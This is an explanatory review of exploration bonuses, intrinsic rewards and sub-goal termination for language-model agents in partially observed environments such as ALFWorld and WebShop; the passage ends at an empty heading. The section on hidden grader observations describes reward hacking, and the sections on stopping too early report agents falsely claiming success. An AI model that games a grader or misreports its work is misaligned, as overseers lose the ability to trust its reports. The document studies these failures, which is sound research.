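# Exploration bonuses and intrinsic rewards for language-model agents in partially observed environments

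## What is partial observation, and what is an intrinsic reward?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many turns. It reads text about its surroundings, takes an action, reads the result, and continues until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of steps. Each such attempt is called an episode. In most settings where people want to use these agents, the text shows only part of the situation. For example, a web page does not show the contents of the pages it links to, and a user's first message rarely contains everything the user knows. Researchers call these settings partially observed environments. The agent has to gather missing information before it can finish its task. Ordinary training rewards the agent only for finishing the task, so some researchers add a second reward for gathering information. This is an intrinsic reward, a number that depends on the agent's own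 experience or beliefs and not on success at the task.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned simulated household tasks into text games of six types. The agent must find an object and either examine it under a lamp or put it somewhere, often after cleaning, heating or cooling it. *ReAct* (2022), a paper on agents that write out their reasoning between actions, prints one of these games in full. The instruction is "put a clean knife in countertop". The opening text lists 25 places in a kitchen, including cabinets, drawers, countertops, a fridge and a sink, but gives no hint of where a knife might be. In the printed game, a knife is in plain view on a countertop. Suppose instead that the only knife is in drawer 2, which is closed. The agent must open the right drawer, take the knife, carry it to the sink, wash it and put it on a countertop.

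### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts, and Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018), in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, match text games to it part by part. For the knife game the match looks like this:

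| Part | Meaning | In the knife game |
|---|---|---|
| States $S$ | every complete situation the world can be in | a list of facts: the knife is in drawer 2, drawer 2 is closed, the knife is dirty, the agent stands at the sink |
| Actions $A$ | what the agent can do | text commands such as "open drawer 2" |
| Transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ | the chance that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | opening a closed drawer makes it open, with probability 1 |
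| Reward $R(s,a)$ | the number that an action earns in a state | 1 when the clean knife reaches a countertop, otherwise 0 |
| Observations $\Omega$ | what the agent can perceive | lines of text such as "The drawer 2 is closed" |
| Observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$ | the chance of seeing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$ | "go to drawer 2" brings up the same line whether or not the knife is inside |

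"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The difficulty is in the last row. A kitchen with the knife in drawer 2 and a kitchen with the knife in cabinet 5 produce the same line of text when the agent walks up to the drawer, so the agent can't tell them apart from that line. Failed commands are just as uninformative, because ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" whether the agent named an object wrongly or stood in the wrong place.

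### Acting on a history or a belief

The simplest agent would map its latest observation straight to an action. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it would then do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and that such fixed rules tend to get stuck in endless loops. Some randomness helps a little, but the agent really needs memory, and a language model can use the transcript of the episode so far. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) define the agent's state as all the observations it has received.

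A belief is a compact alternative to the full history: a probability for each possible hidden state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, probability theory gives the new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, before accounting for the observation. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

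Suppose the agent has narrowed the knife's location to three drawers and three closed cabinets. Knives are usually kept in drawers, so it gives each drawer a probability of 1/4 and each cabinet 1/12. It opens drawer 1 and finds no knife. That observation has probability 0 if the knife is in drawer 1 and probability 1 otherwise, so the agent sets drawer 1's probability to 0 and divides the others by their total, 3/4, to make them sum to 1. Drawers 2 and 3 now have a probability of 1/3 each, and the cabinets 1/9 each.

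When actions can fail, the agent's belief never becomes quite so certain. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells with a visible goal in cell 3. The agent starts in one of the other three cells with equal probability, and each move has a 10% chance of going the wrong way. After two moves east without sight of the goal, the agent's belief is a probability of 0.736 for the easternmost cell and still 0.100 for the westernmost. A correctly computed belief is useful because, as they also point out, the agent's past actions and observations can tell it nothing more about the present state.

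A language model predicts its next words from the transcript rather than computing this formula, and any estimate of where the knife lies is implicit in those predictions. The estimate can be poor even when the transcript contains all the evidence. *ReAct* prints one episode in which an agent without written reasoning picks up the knife, tries to wash it while standing at a countertop, reads "Nothing happens", and then keeps repeating the same cycle of commands. With written reasoning, the agent completes that game. One game is little evidence of how often this happens, but in 2026 Dupty and colleagues still report invalid commands and loops in ALFWorld in agents trained with reinforcement learning.

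### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The training program samples episodes from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that actions from the better episodes become more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action, with a reward that is typically zero until the text is complete. An agent's transcript also contains text the model did not write, such as search results or descriptions of drawers. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent, masks out that text so that training changes only the probabilities of the model's own reasoning, queries and answers.

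How far to push each action depends on its advantage. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the total to expect from $s$ under the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time from some point, and 80% of the time once it has opened drawer 2. Opening drawer 2 then has an advantage of 0.5. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. In practice these quantities are unknown, and the two dominant algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate them.

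Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It typically relies on a learned value function (often called a critic) to estimate $V$, and it makes several rounds of updates on each batch of episodes. To stop those updates from running away, it takes the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes

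$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by a fifth. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any restraint −0.39. Clipping only takes away the incentive for a larger change; as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, it does not limit the ratio itself.

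Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. That is a large saving, since the critic is typically as big as the model in training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others. In the notation of *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026):

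$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this training as making the model more like the attempts that the grader marked correct and less like the others. In this form, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the command that opened the right drawer or to an unnecessary walk to the toaster.

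### When every attempt fails

ALFWorld gives an outcome reward, which *Multi$^2$* (2026) describes as sparse feedback, with success only on completion of the full instruction. If one attempt in a group of eight at the knife game succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt then gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, which is a usable signal. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about what to do differently. An attempt that found and washed the knife and then ran out of steps gets the same reward as one that walked back and forth to cabinet 1.

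Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. This penalty still applies when every attempt in a group fails, but it is unrelated to the task. PPO also gets stuck, because after enough failures its critic learns to predict zero everywhere, and rewards of zero then produce advantages of zero.

On a hard task, every attempt in a group usually fails. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. Hidden objects make success less likely because reaching a closed container takes one step, opening it takes another, and steps are limited. Shridhar and colleagues cut their training episodes off at 50 steps.

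### Adding an intrinsic reward

The remedy under study here gives the agent something to earn before it first succeeds:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} + w \times \text{intrinsic reward}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the extra term counts. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) state this form for reinforcement learning in general in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with a weight that can shrink during training. Dupty and colleagues use it for language-model agents with a fixed weight. The extra term is also called an exploration bonus when it is meant to push the agent toward what it has not yet tried or does not yet know.

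Most of these rewards belong to one of three families. Novelty rewards are larger when similar observations have occurred less often, so the agent gets a reward for its first look into drawer 2 and a smaller one, or none, for its fifth. Information-gain rewards are larger the more an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about a hidden fact, such as the location of the knife. In the third family, a language model scores events by how interesting or useful they look, and might score "picks up the knife" above "looks at the toaster".

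Suppose four attempts at the knife game all fail, the intrinsic reward is 1 for each place inspected for the first time, and its weight $w$ is 0.1. The attempts inspect 4, 8, 8 and 12 places, so their total rewards are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2. GRPO now assigns advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the model learns to search more widely. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any positive weight, even $w = 0.001$, would give the same advantages when all the attempts fail.

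The weight $w$ matters once some attempts succeed. At $w = 0.1$, an attempt that inspects five places and finishes the task earns 1.5, while one that inspects all 25 places and never washes the knife earns 2.5. Caron and colleagues note that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and that if the reward persists, it may steer the trained policy away from the best solution to the original task. They therefore want bonuses that fade to zero as the agent learns its environment.

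A perfect planner in a POMDP would not need intrinsic rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. The value of opening a drawer is whatever it adds to the expected reward, so a perfect planner would search exactly as much as the task requires. The case for intrinsic rewards is practical. Trained agents are not perfect planners, and they may never learn from an outcome reward alone that searching is useful.

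### Three things that can be hidden

In the formal sense, partial observation means that part of the environment's state is hidden from the agent, such as a knife in a closed drawer. The agent can reveal some of that hidden state by looking, and exploration bonuses encourage it to do so.

The true objective can also be hidden from the agent. In the *ReAct* kitchen example, the agent is told to put "a clean knife" on a "countertop", and the kitchen has two knives and three countertops. The game accepts any combination, but a person who gave the same order might have meant one particular knife, and the agent couldn't find out which by opening drawers. Yuan and colleagues observe that players of text games such as *Zork* are seldom told the goals and have to discover them by exploring. A designer can model this in a POMDP by including the objective in the hidden state. Asking the user a question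 then becomes another information-gathering action.

Finally, the agent's conduct can be hidden from the grader. *ReAct* includes an episode in which an agent with a restricted form of written reasoning takes the knife, never washes it, and puts it on the countertop. The game gives its usual confirmation, "You put the knife 1 in/on the countertop 1", and continues, because it tracks all the facts and the knife is still dirty. A grader who saw only that confirmation could not tell the episode from a success. A more thorough search by the agent does not help, because the grader is the one missing observations, and training against such a grader can reinforce leaving the knife unwashed. This is one way to get reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for.

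### Other test environments

Experiments on these questions also use four environments besides ALFWorld. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must search for, configure and buy a product that fits a written request, such as a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under 50 dollars. NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, shows the player only what the character has seen or senses, and ends permanently when the character dies. Jericho is a software interface that lets programs play text adventures written for people, such as *Zork*. In Twenty Questions, the agent must identify an object that another player has in mind by asking at most twenty yes-or-no questions.

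## How does an agent pursue a sub-goal whose completion it cannot see?

An agent on a long task usually works through sub-goals, which are intermediate conditions it tries to bring about on the way to the task's goal. In the knife game, these might be finding a knife, washing it and putting it on a countertop. The agent has to decide which sub-goal to pursue, and when to declare it done and move on. If the agent saw the full state, it could check directly whether the sub-goal was complete. When part of the state is hidden, it has to infer this from its observations.

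*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines a goal as a condition on the history of states and actions, for example that the agent eventually reaches a certain state. Because the condition concerns hidden states, a history can meet it without any observation that reveals this. An agent can therefore finish a sub-goal and keep working on it, or fail at one and carry on as if it had succeeded. In computer work, for example, a command that restarts a web service may return before the service is running again, and a shop's page may show a confirmation for an order that the server has rejected.

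### Murphy's model of goals and termination

Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, lets the agent decide when a goal is finished and which goal to pursue next. He builds on a scheme by Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2026), in which the agent also makes both decisions but sees the full state. Murphy's agent has only an internal state $z_t$, a summary of its history that may be a belief. From $z_t$ and its current goal $g_t$, it chooses an ordinary action $a_t$ and a "done action" $d_t$, which is 0 if it keeps the goal and 1 if it declares the goal finished. When $d_t$ is 1, a second policy selects a new goal. The agent keeps its internal state across the switch because what it knows about the world still applies.

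Since the agent cannot check whether the goal holds, Murphy adds a satisfaction model, which turns the agent's evidence into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma_t = \sigma(g_t \mid z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, z_{t+1})$$

Its inputs are the goal, the action, the new observation, and the internal state before and after the step. The output works like a probability that the goal is now satisfied, and it enters the reward from which the agent learns to pursue goals:

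$$\bar r_{t+1} = \big[(1-d_t) + d_t\,\sigma_t\big]\, r_{t+1} + d_t\,(1-\sigma_t)\, r_{\min}$$

If the agent continues, the formula gives the environment's reward $r_{t+1}$. If the agent declares the goal finished, the formula gives a weighted average of that reward and $r_{\min}$, a penalty for wrong termination. The weight on the penalty is the estimated probability that the goal is not satisfied.

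Murphy gives two ways to value a goal. The simpler one counts nothing after the done action. The other adds the value of the best goal the agent could pursue next. Suppose an agent can restart a service in two equally quick ways, one of which erases logs it will need for its next sub-goal. The first method gives both restarts the same value, while the second gives a higher value to the one that keeps the logs.

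The model also has two trivial solutions that a designer must rule out. The agent can declare every goal done at once, so that each lasts one step, or it can never declare any goal done, which leaves it without sub-goals in any useful sense. Murphy suggests remedies such as a minimum duration for goals or a penalty for deliberation. His note is a formal proposal and reports no experiments.

### A service that may have restarted

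Suppose an agent restarts a service and thinks it 70% likely that the restart worked. It then reads the message "OK". This message appears 95% of the time after a successful restart and 40% of the time after a failed one, perhaps because it only confirms that the command ran. The agent's new belief is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.665}{0.785} \approx 0.85$$

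If the reward is 1 for stopping correctly and −5 for stopping wrongly, then with a satisfaction estimate of 0.847, Murphy's formula gives the value of stopping as $0.847 \times 1 + 0.153 \times (-5) \approx 0.08$. This is barely above 0, the value assumed here for not stopping. The two options are equally good when the estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83, so without the message, the agent should not have stopped.

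Now suppose the agent can run another check, such as sending the service a test request. Let the check have the same error rates, and let its errors be independent of the first message's. The agent will stop if the check also comes back "OK" and leave the matter open if it does not. The expected value of this plan is $0.847 \times 0.95 - 5 \times 0.153 \times 0.40 \approx 0.50$. The check therefore adds about 0.42, and it pays if it costs less than that. Further checks add less and less:

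| "OK" results so far | Belief that the service is running | Value of stopping now | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

If each check reduces the reward by 0.1, an agent that looks one check ahead stops after the third "OK". Rereading the same log line would add nothing, since the agent's belief already accounts for it. If stopping wrongly carried no penalty, stopping would always be worth at least 0, so no result could change the decision and even a check that reduced the reward only slightly would be a waste.

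### Where the satisfaction estimate comes from

The example took the 95% and 40% as given. A real agent has to learn its satisfaction model, and for that it needs a target $Y$ that indicates whether the goal was in fact satisfied. Murphy proposes the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

$$L = -\big[\,Y \log \sigma + (1-Y)\log(1-\sigma)\,\big]$$

The target may come from an environment label, an observable certificate such as a receipt, hindsight, or a separate belief over hidden states. In the last case, $Y$ is the total probability that the belief assigns to states in which the goal holds, so for the service it would be 0.85. This target is only as accurate as the probabilities used to form the belief. If "OK" actually appeared after 80% of failed restarts, the agent would be training towards too high a value.

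The model's own estimate $\sigma$ cannot serve as the target $Y$. The loss corrects the model in proportion to the difference $Y - \sigma$, which is always zero if $Y$ is a copy of $\sigma$. A model that gives 0.9 to every restart, successful or not, would never receive a correction. If training could also adjust the copy, the loss would be smallest when $\sigma$ is exactly 0 or 1, so the model would become more certain without becoming more accurate.

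### Tracking progress in text

Several language-model agents in use today have a counterpart to Murphy's done action, though none implement his equations. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full transcript with a short summary that includes a line of text for the current stage, such as "find a knife". At each step the model decides whether to keep the latest observation, estimates whether the current stage is complete, and picks an action. While the stage stays the same, the program keeps a list of the actions already tried, so that the agent does not open drawer 1 twice. Jiang and colleagues call the summary a belief state, but it contains no probabilities, so the agent can move to the next stage or stay in the current one but cannot record that it is 85% sure the stage is complete.

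Jiang and colleagues create the training targets in hindsight, by marking the critical actions in successful episodes, those without which the episode would have failed. A language model then writes a progress description for each critical action. Where the original agent did something unnecessary, the training data replace that action with the next critical one. In a partially observed environment, this replacement uses information the agent lacked. If the agent opened drawer 1, found nothing, and then found the knife in drawer 2, the corrected example has it go straight to drawer 2. A model can learn from such examples where knives usually are, but it gets little practice in searching.

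Jiang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on eight environments from the AgentGym suite, where it completed 81.0% of tasks. ATLAS, the best earlier model trained on the same episodes, completed 65.4%. The difference is 15.6 percentage points; the 23.9% improvement reported in the paper is relative. Episodes took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, another earlier model. Much of the gain came from ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, where success rose from 42.0% to 85.5%. ATLAS did better in two of the eight environments.

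In a test on ALFWorld with a 1-billion-parameter model, training on all actions from successful episodes gave 48.5% success. Keeping only the actions that advanced progress gave 80.5%, and substituting critical actions for unnecessary ones gave 84.5%. All three versions read the full transcript. Replacing it with the short summary raised success to 90.0% and halved the number of input tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from better training examples, and the summary mainly reduced the computation needed to run the agent.

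### Estimating progress in hindsight

Asking an agent to estimate its progress without training it to do so can lower its success rate. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents on WebShop estimate their progress before each action. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case the agent put its progress at 80% because it thought a colour was selected when the page only listed it as available.

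They then gave the agents example episodes in which the same model, after seeing how the episode ended, had estimated the progress at each step. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random numbers and made-up explanations gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the content of the estimates can explain only about two points of the improvement.

Their training method, RePro, builds on this. The agent writes an estimate $\tilde p_t$ at each step. After the episode it sees the full transcript and the outcome, and writes a second estimate $p_t$ for every step. The reward for a step is then the change in the hindsight estimate:

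$$r_p(t) = \beta\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

If the hindsight estimates are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, the four rewards are 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6, each multiplied by $\beta$. They add up to $\beta$ times the difference between the last estimate and the first, so an agent gains nothing overall by undoing its progress and repeating it. Another term rewards agreement between the two sets of estimates, to teach the agent to judge its progress correctly while it acts. Both sets come from the same model, and they can agree even when both are wrong. Only the known outcome and a penalty tie the estimates to what actually happened. The penalty applies when the agent's own estimates do not start at 0 or, in successful episodes, do not end at 1.

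On WebShop, RePro raised average success late in training by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with reinforcement learning in which the agent also had to estimate its progress but got no reward for doing so. On ALFWorld, the smallest model's success rate rose from 78.5% to 96.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 97.5%, but a much simpler variant that only penalized badly formatted estimates did about as well, at 97.8%.

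It is less clear whether the agents became better at judging their own progress. Ma and colleagues measured how much the progress estimates differed between successful and failed episodes. The gap was under 2 percentage points for the baseline and between 6 and 32 points for RePro. However, the RePro figures are for hindsight estimates, which the model writes after it knows the outcome, so they do not establish that the agent could tell success from failure while it was still acting.

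### Proposing sub-goals and penalizing clear mistakes

In *HIPIF*, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write its own sub-goals. After every action, the model writes whether the current sub-goal is complete and why. If it judges the sub-goal incomplete, it chooses another action. Otherwise, the program compresses the history of that sub-goal into a short record, and the model proposes the next sub-goal. If the model wrongly judges a sub-goal complete, the agent loses the details of work it has not finished.

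Success at the task earns 10. In addition, fixed rules subtract 0.1 for mistakes that a program can recognize:

- a sub-goal that mentions no object or place in the environment
- a sub-goal that ends in an error message such as "Nothing happens", if the episode as a whole succeeds
- the third occurrence of the same action with the same result within one sub-goal
- output in the wrong format

These penalties are small next to 10. If half the steps in a group come from successful attempts, the standard deviation of the step scores is about 5, so a penalty lowers a step's advantage by only 0.02. If every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the penalties, as it does any small bonus under GRPO. When one step in ten is penalized in such a group, those steps get an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33. The agent can therefore learn to avoid loops before it has ever succeeded.

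None of the rules directly checks whether the agent was right to call a sub-goal complete, so that judgement improves only through its effect on the final outcome, except in cases that end in an error message. The judgement still seems to help. On ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 95.2% of the time with the written reflection and 64.7% without it. On ScienceWorld the figures were 64.8% and 49.2%. The reflection also covers what to do next, so the completion check may account for only part of the improvement.

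Diao and colleagues show one failure in detail. The task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in the toilet. The version without reflection placed the first roll and began looking for the second. It then moved on to "Put the second toiletpaper in the toilet" without finding one, and the game returned "Nothing happens".

Across all ALFWorld tasks, the full method scored 96.1%, while GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken in the same situation, scored 93.8%. Some of the baseline figures may be unreliable, because the published table gives two different algorithms identical scores on all six ALFWorld task types.

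### Mazes covered in fog

Progress estimates are of little use to an agent that ignores what it has already learned. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models asked to walk to a goal square in a text maze. Fog covered most of the maze at first. The agent could see up to three cells in each direction unless a wall blocked the view, and any cell it had seen stayed visible. It also had the full conversation and a list of its past positions and moves.

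GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither raising its reasoning effort nor showing it its earlier reasoning helped. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking in its reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The models reasoned almost entirely about their current position and next step. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems, and they left partial observation to future work. They give no failure rates for these tests, and all three models date from 2025, so the results are a warning about this type of error but don't measure how common it is now.

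In mazes without fog, the same researchers found that GPT-OSS-20B handled sub-goals well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. It was less reliable at choosing sub-goals. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

### Stopping too early

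*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) names the two possible errors: premature termination, in which an agent stops before meeting the required conditions, and a termination miss, in which it keeps acting after producing its final answer. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that both errors are common, though each study uses its own tasks and its own definition of "too early" or "too late".

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, with up to 150 actions per case. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Only 219 reached the action limit. A higher limit would probably not have helped the agents that finished early, nearly all of which had done some of the work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), one agent asked to carry out a research project mistook the end of a stage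 for the end of the task. It wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction, and stopped after about 65 seconds without running any experiment.

Some agents report success without making any progress. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) compares the reports of agents in simulated physical environments with the true state. Correct reports came promptly, on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the agent first met the goal. But in 65% to 88% of false success reports, depending on the model, the agent had not achieved any part of the goal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that operate everyday apps and signal explicitly when they are done. In 75.8% of their failures, the agents claimed success but the app's database contradicted the claim. These false claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after very little exploration.

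Misleading evidence makes the judgement harder. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on deliberately altered web tasks. In one task, Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a return, received a forged success response, and finished without looking at the order's status. The forged response was a false "OK" like the one in the service example, and looking at the order page would have been the second check. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99% to 100% of the altered tasks, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The tasks were built to be difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary browsing.

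A check only helps if the agent knows it needs one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents finished a task and then estimated how likely they were to have succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model's average estimate was 77%, but it had succeeded 22% of the time. If the reward for stopping were 1 after a success and −1 after a failure, an agent with that estimate would expect a reward of 0.54 when the true expected reward was −0.56. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to produce the most accurate estimates, but these were still too high. Such overestimates can be honest errors of judgement rather than reward hacking.

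### Stopping too late

Coding agents often keep working after they have solved the problem. *Termination Lag* (2026) records when an agent first produces a correct patch. In its main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after that point. The agents spent most of those steps on verification and exploration, and sometimes a later edit broke the solution. Not all of the extra steps were wasted, because the agent did not know when its patch was correct, and the service example shows that several extra checks can be worthwhile. The edits that broke a working patch were more clearly mistakes.

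Agents also persist when a task has become impossible. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents permanent obstacles and marked the step at which they had enough evidence to realize the obstacles were permanent. Only 20.1% of runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 33.5% continued to the 80-step limit. When agents had a tool for escalating the problem, 45.3% of runs ended within ten steps and 6.6% reached the limit. The tool created a small risk of giving up too soon. When the fault cleared by itself after two failed attempts, ten runs still handed the task over, and none of them left a working patch.

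Giving an agent more information about stopping does not reliably teach it when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged whether each search result was useful and then often ignored their own judgement. One model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. On questions where the search tool failed three times and then recovered, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Having a program enforce the stopping rule worked better than telling agents the rule.

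*TESS* (2026), a planning system for household robots, goes further and uses a program instead of the language model to decide when the task is complete. At the start of an episode, the model translates the instruction into a list of conditions on specific objects. The program then checks those conditions against everything the robot has observed so far. This removes the risk that the model will wrongly conclude that it has finished, but a mistake in the translation would affect the whole episode, and the program still cannot check an object that the robot has not seen.

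## How well do language-model agents explore without an added reward?

An agent that stops at the wrong moment has misjudged what it already knows. Agents also fail earlier, because they never look in the right place or because they see the decisive fact and don't use it. How often these earlier failures happen without an exploration bonus determines how much a bonus could help.

Researchers distinguish exploration, which gathers new information, from exploitation, which uses information the agent already has. In the knife game, opening an unopened drawer is exploration, and carrying the knife to the sink is exploitation. *Aegis* (2025) attributes 27% to 30% of the failures of three OpenAI models to the agent not gathering information it needed. In a file system, for example, agents were often wrong about which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong place.

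### Telling exploration errors from exploitation errors

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures these two kinds of error, which a success rate does not distinguish, from the agent's actions alone. It counts only the moves that no reasonable plan would include. Comparing the agent with a perfect plan does not help much, because many different plans are reasonable when part of the environment is hidden.

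Their agent walks around a grid one cell at a time. It sees its position, the open directions and whatever its current cell contains. Some cells contain sub-goals, which have random four-character names so that the model can't rely on everyday knowledge. Before completing a sub-goal, the agent may have to complete one or all of a set of others. Visiting a sub-goal reveals which others it depends on and leads to, but not where they are. The agent wins if it completes the final sub-goal within a limit of three moves per open cell on the map.

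A sub-goal is "pending" once the agent knows where it is and has met its prerequisites, but has not yet gone back to complete it. At each step, a program works out which destinations make sense:

| Situation | Sensible destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | known cells the agent has not entered | exploration error |
| The final sub-goal is pending | the cell of the final sub-goal | exploitation error |
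| Other sub-goals are pending and no unentered cells remain | the cells of the pending sub-goals | exploitation error |
| Other sub-goals are pending and unentered cells remain | all of the above cells except the final goal's | both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent closer to none of these destinations. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which covers the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a sub-goal:

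$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of separate loops in the path, $e_t$ counts every trip between the same two neighbouring cells after the second, and $n_t$ counts every visit to the same cell after the second. When there are several sensible destinations, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

Suppose the agent has already seen three cells in a row, A, B and C. Walking A–B–C–B–A leaves the score at 0, because going to the end of a corridor and coming back is reasonable. If the agent then returns to B, it has travelled between A and B three times and stood in B three times, so the score rises to 2. Continuing to C raises it to 3, and both of these moves are errors.

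Across the 13 models Park and colleagues tested, the logarithm of the exploration error rate strongly predicted the success rate ($R^2 = 0.947$), while the exploitation error rate barely predicted it ($R^2 = 0.006$). The task design partly explains this difference, because an agent cannot complete a sub-goal it has not found, and an agent that finds few sub-goals has few chances to make exploitation errors. The result therefore doesn't prove that exploitation is easy.

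Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every episode, so these maps are too easy to rank the strongest models. In the second half of an episode, though, Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to a known target, while Claude tended to go through cells it had already visited, even when a route through new ones was equally short.

Weaker models did much worse, but most of their trouble disappeared when a program gave them a summary of the episode at every step. The summary listed the cells they had visited, the reachable cells they had not, and the sub-goals ready for completion:

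| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

Each row covers only 27 episodes, but the gains are large. The agent could have worked out everything in the summary from its own transcript, so much of what looked like poor exploration was a failure to keep track of information it already had, as in the fog-covered mazes of Arghal and colleagues. Instructions also helped. Of four prompts for GPT-4.1, the one that told it to prioritize unvisited cells gave the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate.

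Everyday knowledge can help or hinder the search. On four hand-made maps about cooking pasta, replacing the random names with meaningful ones raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45% (from 3 to 9 of 20 episodes). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, but it made exploration errors more often.

### Settling on an option too soon

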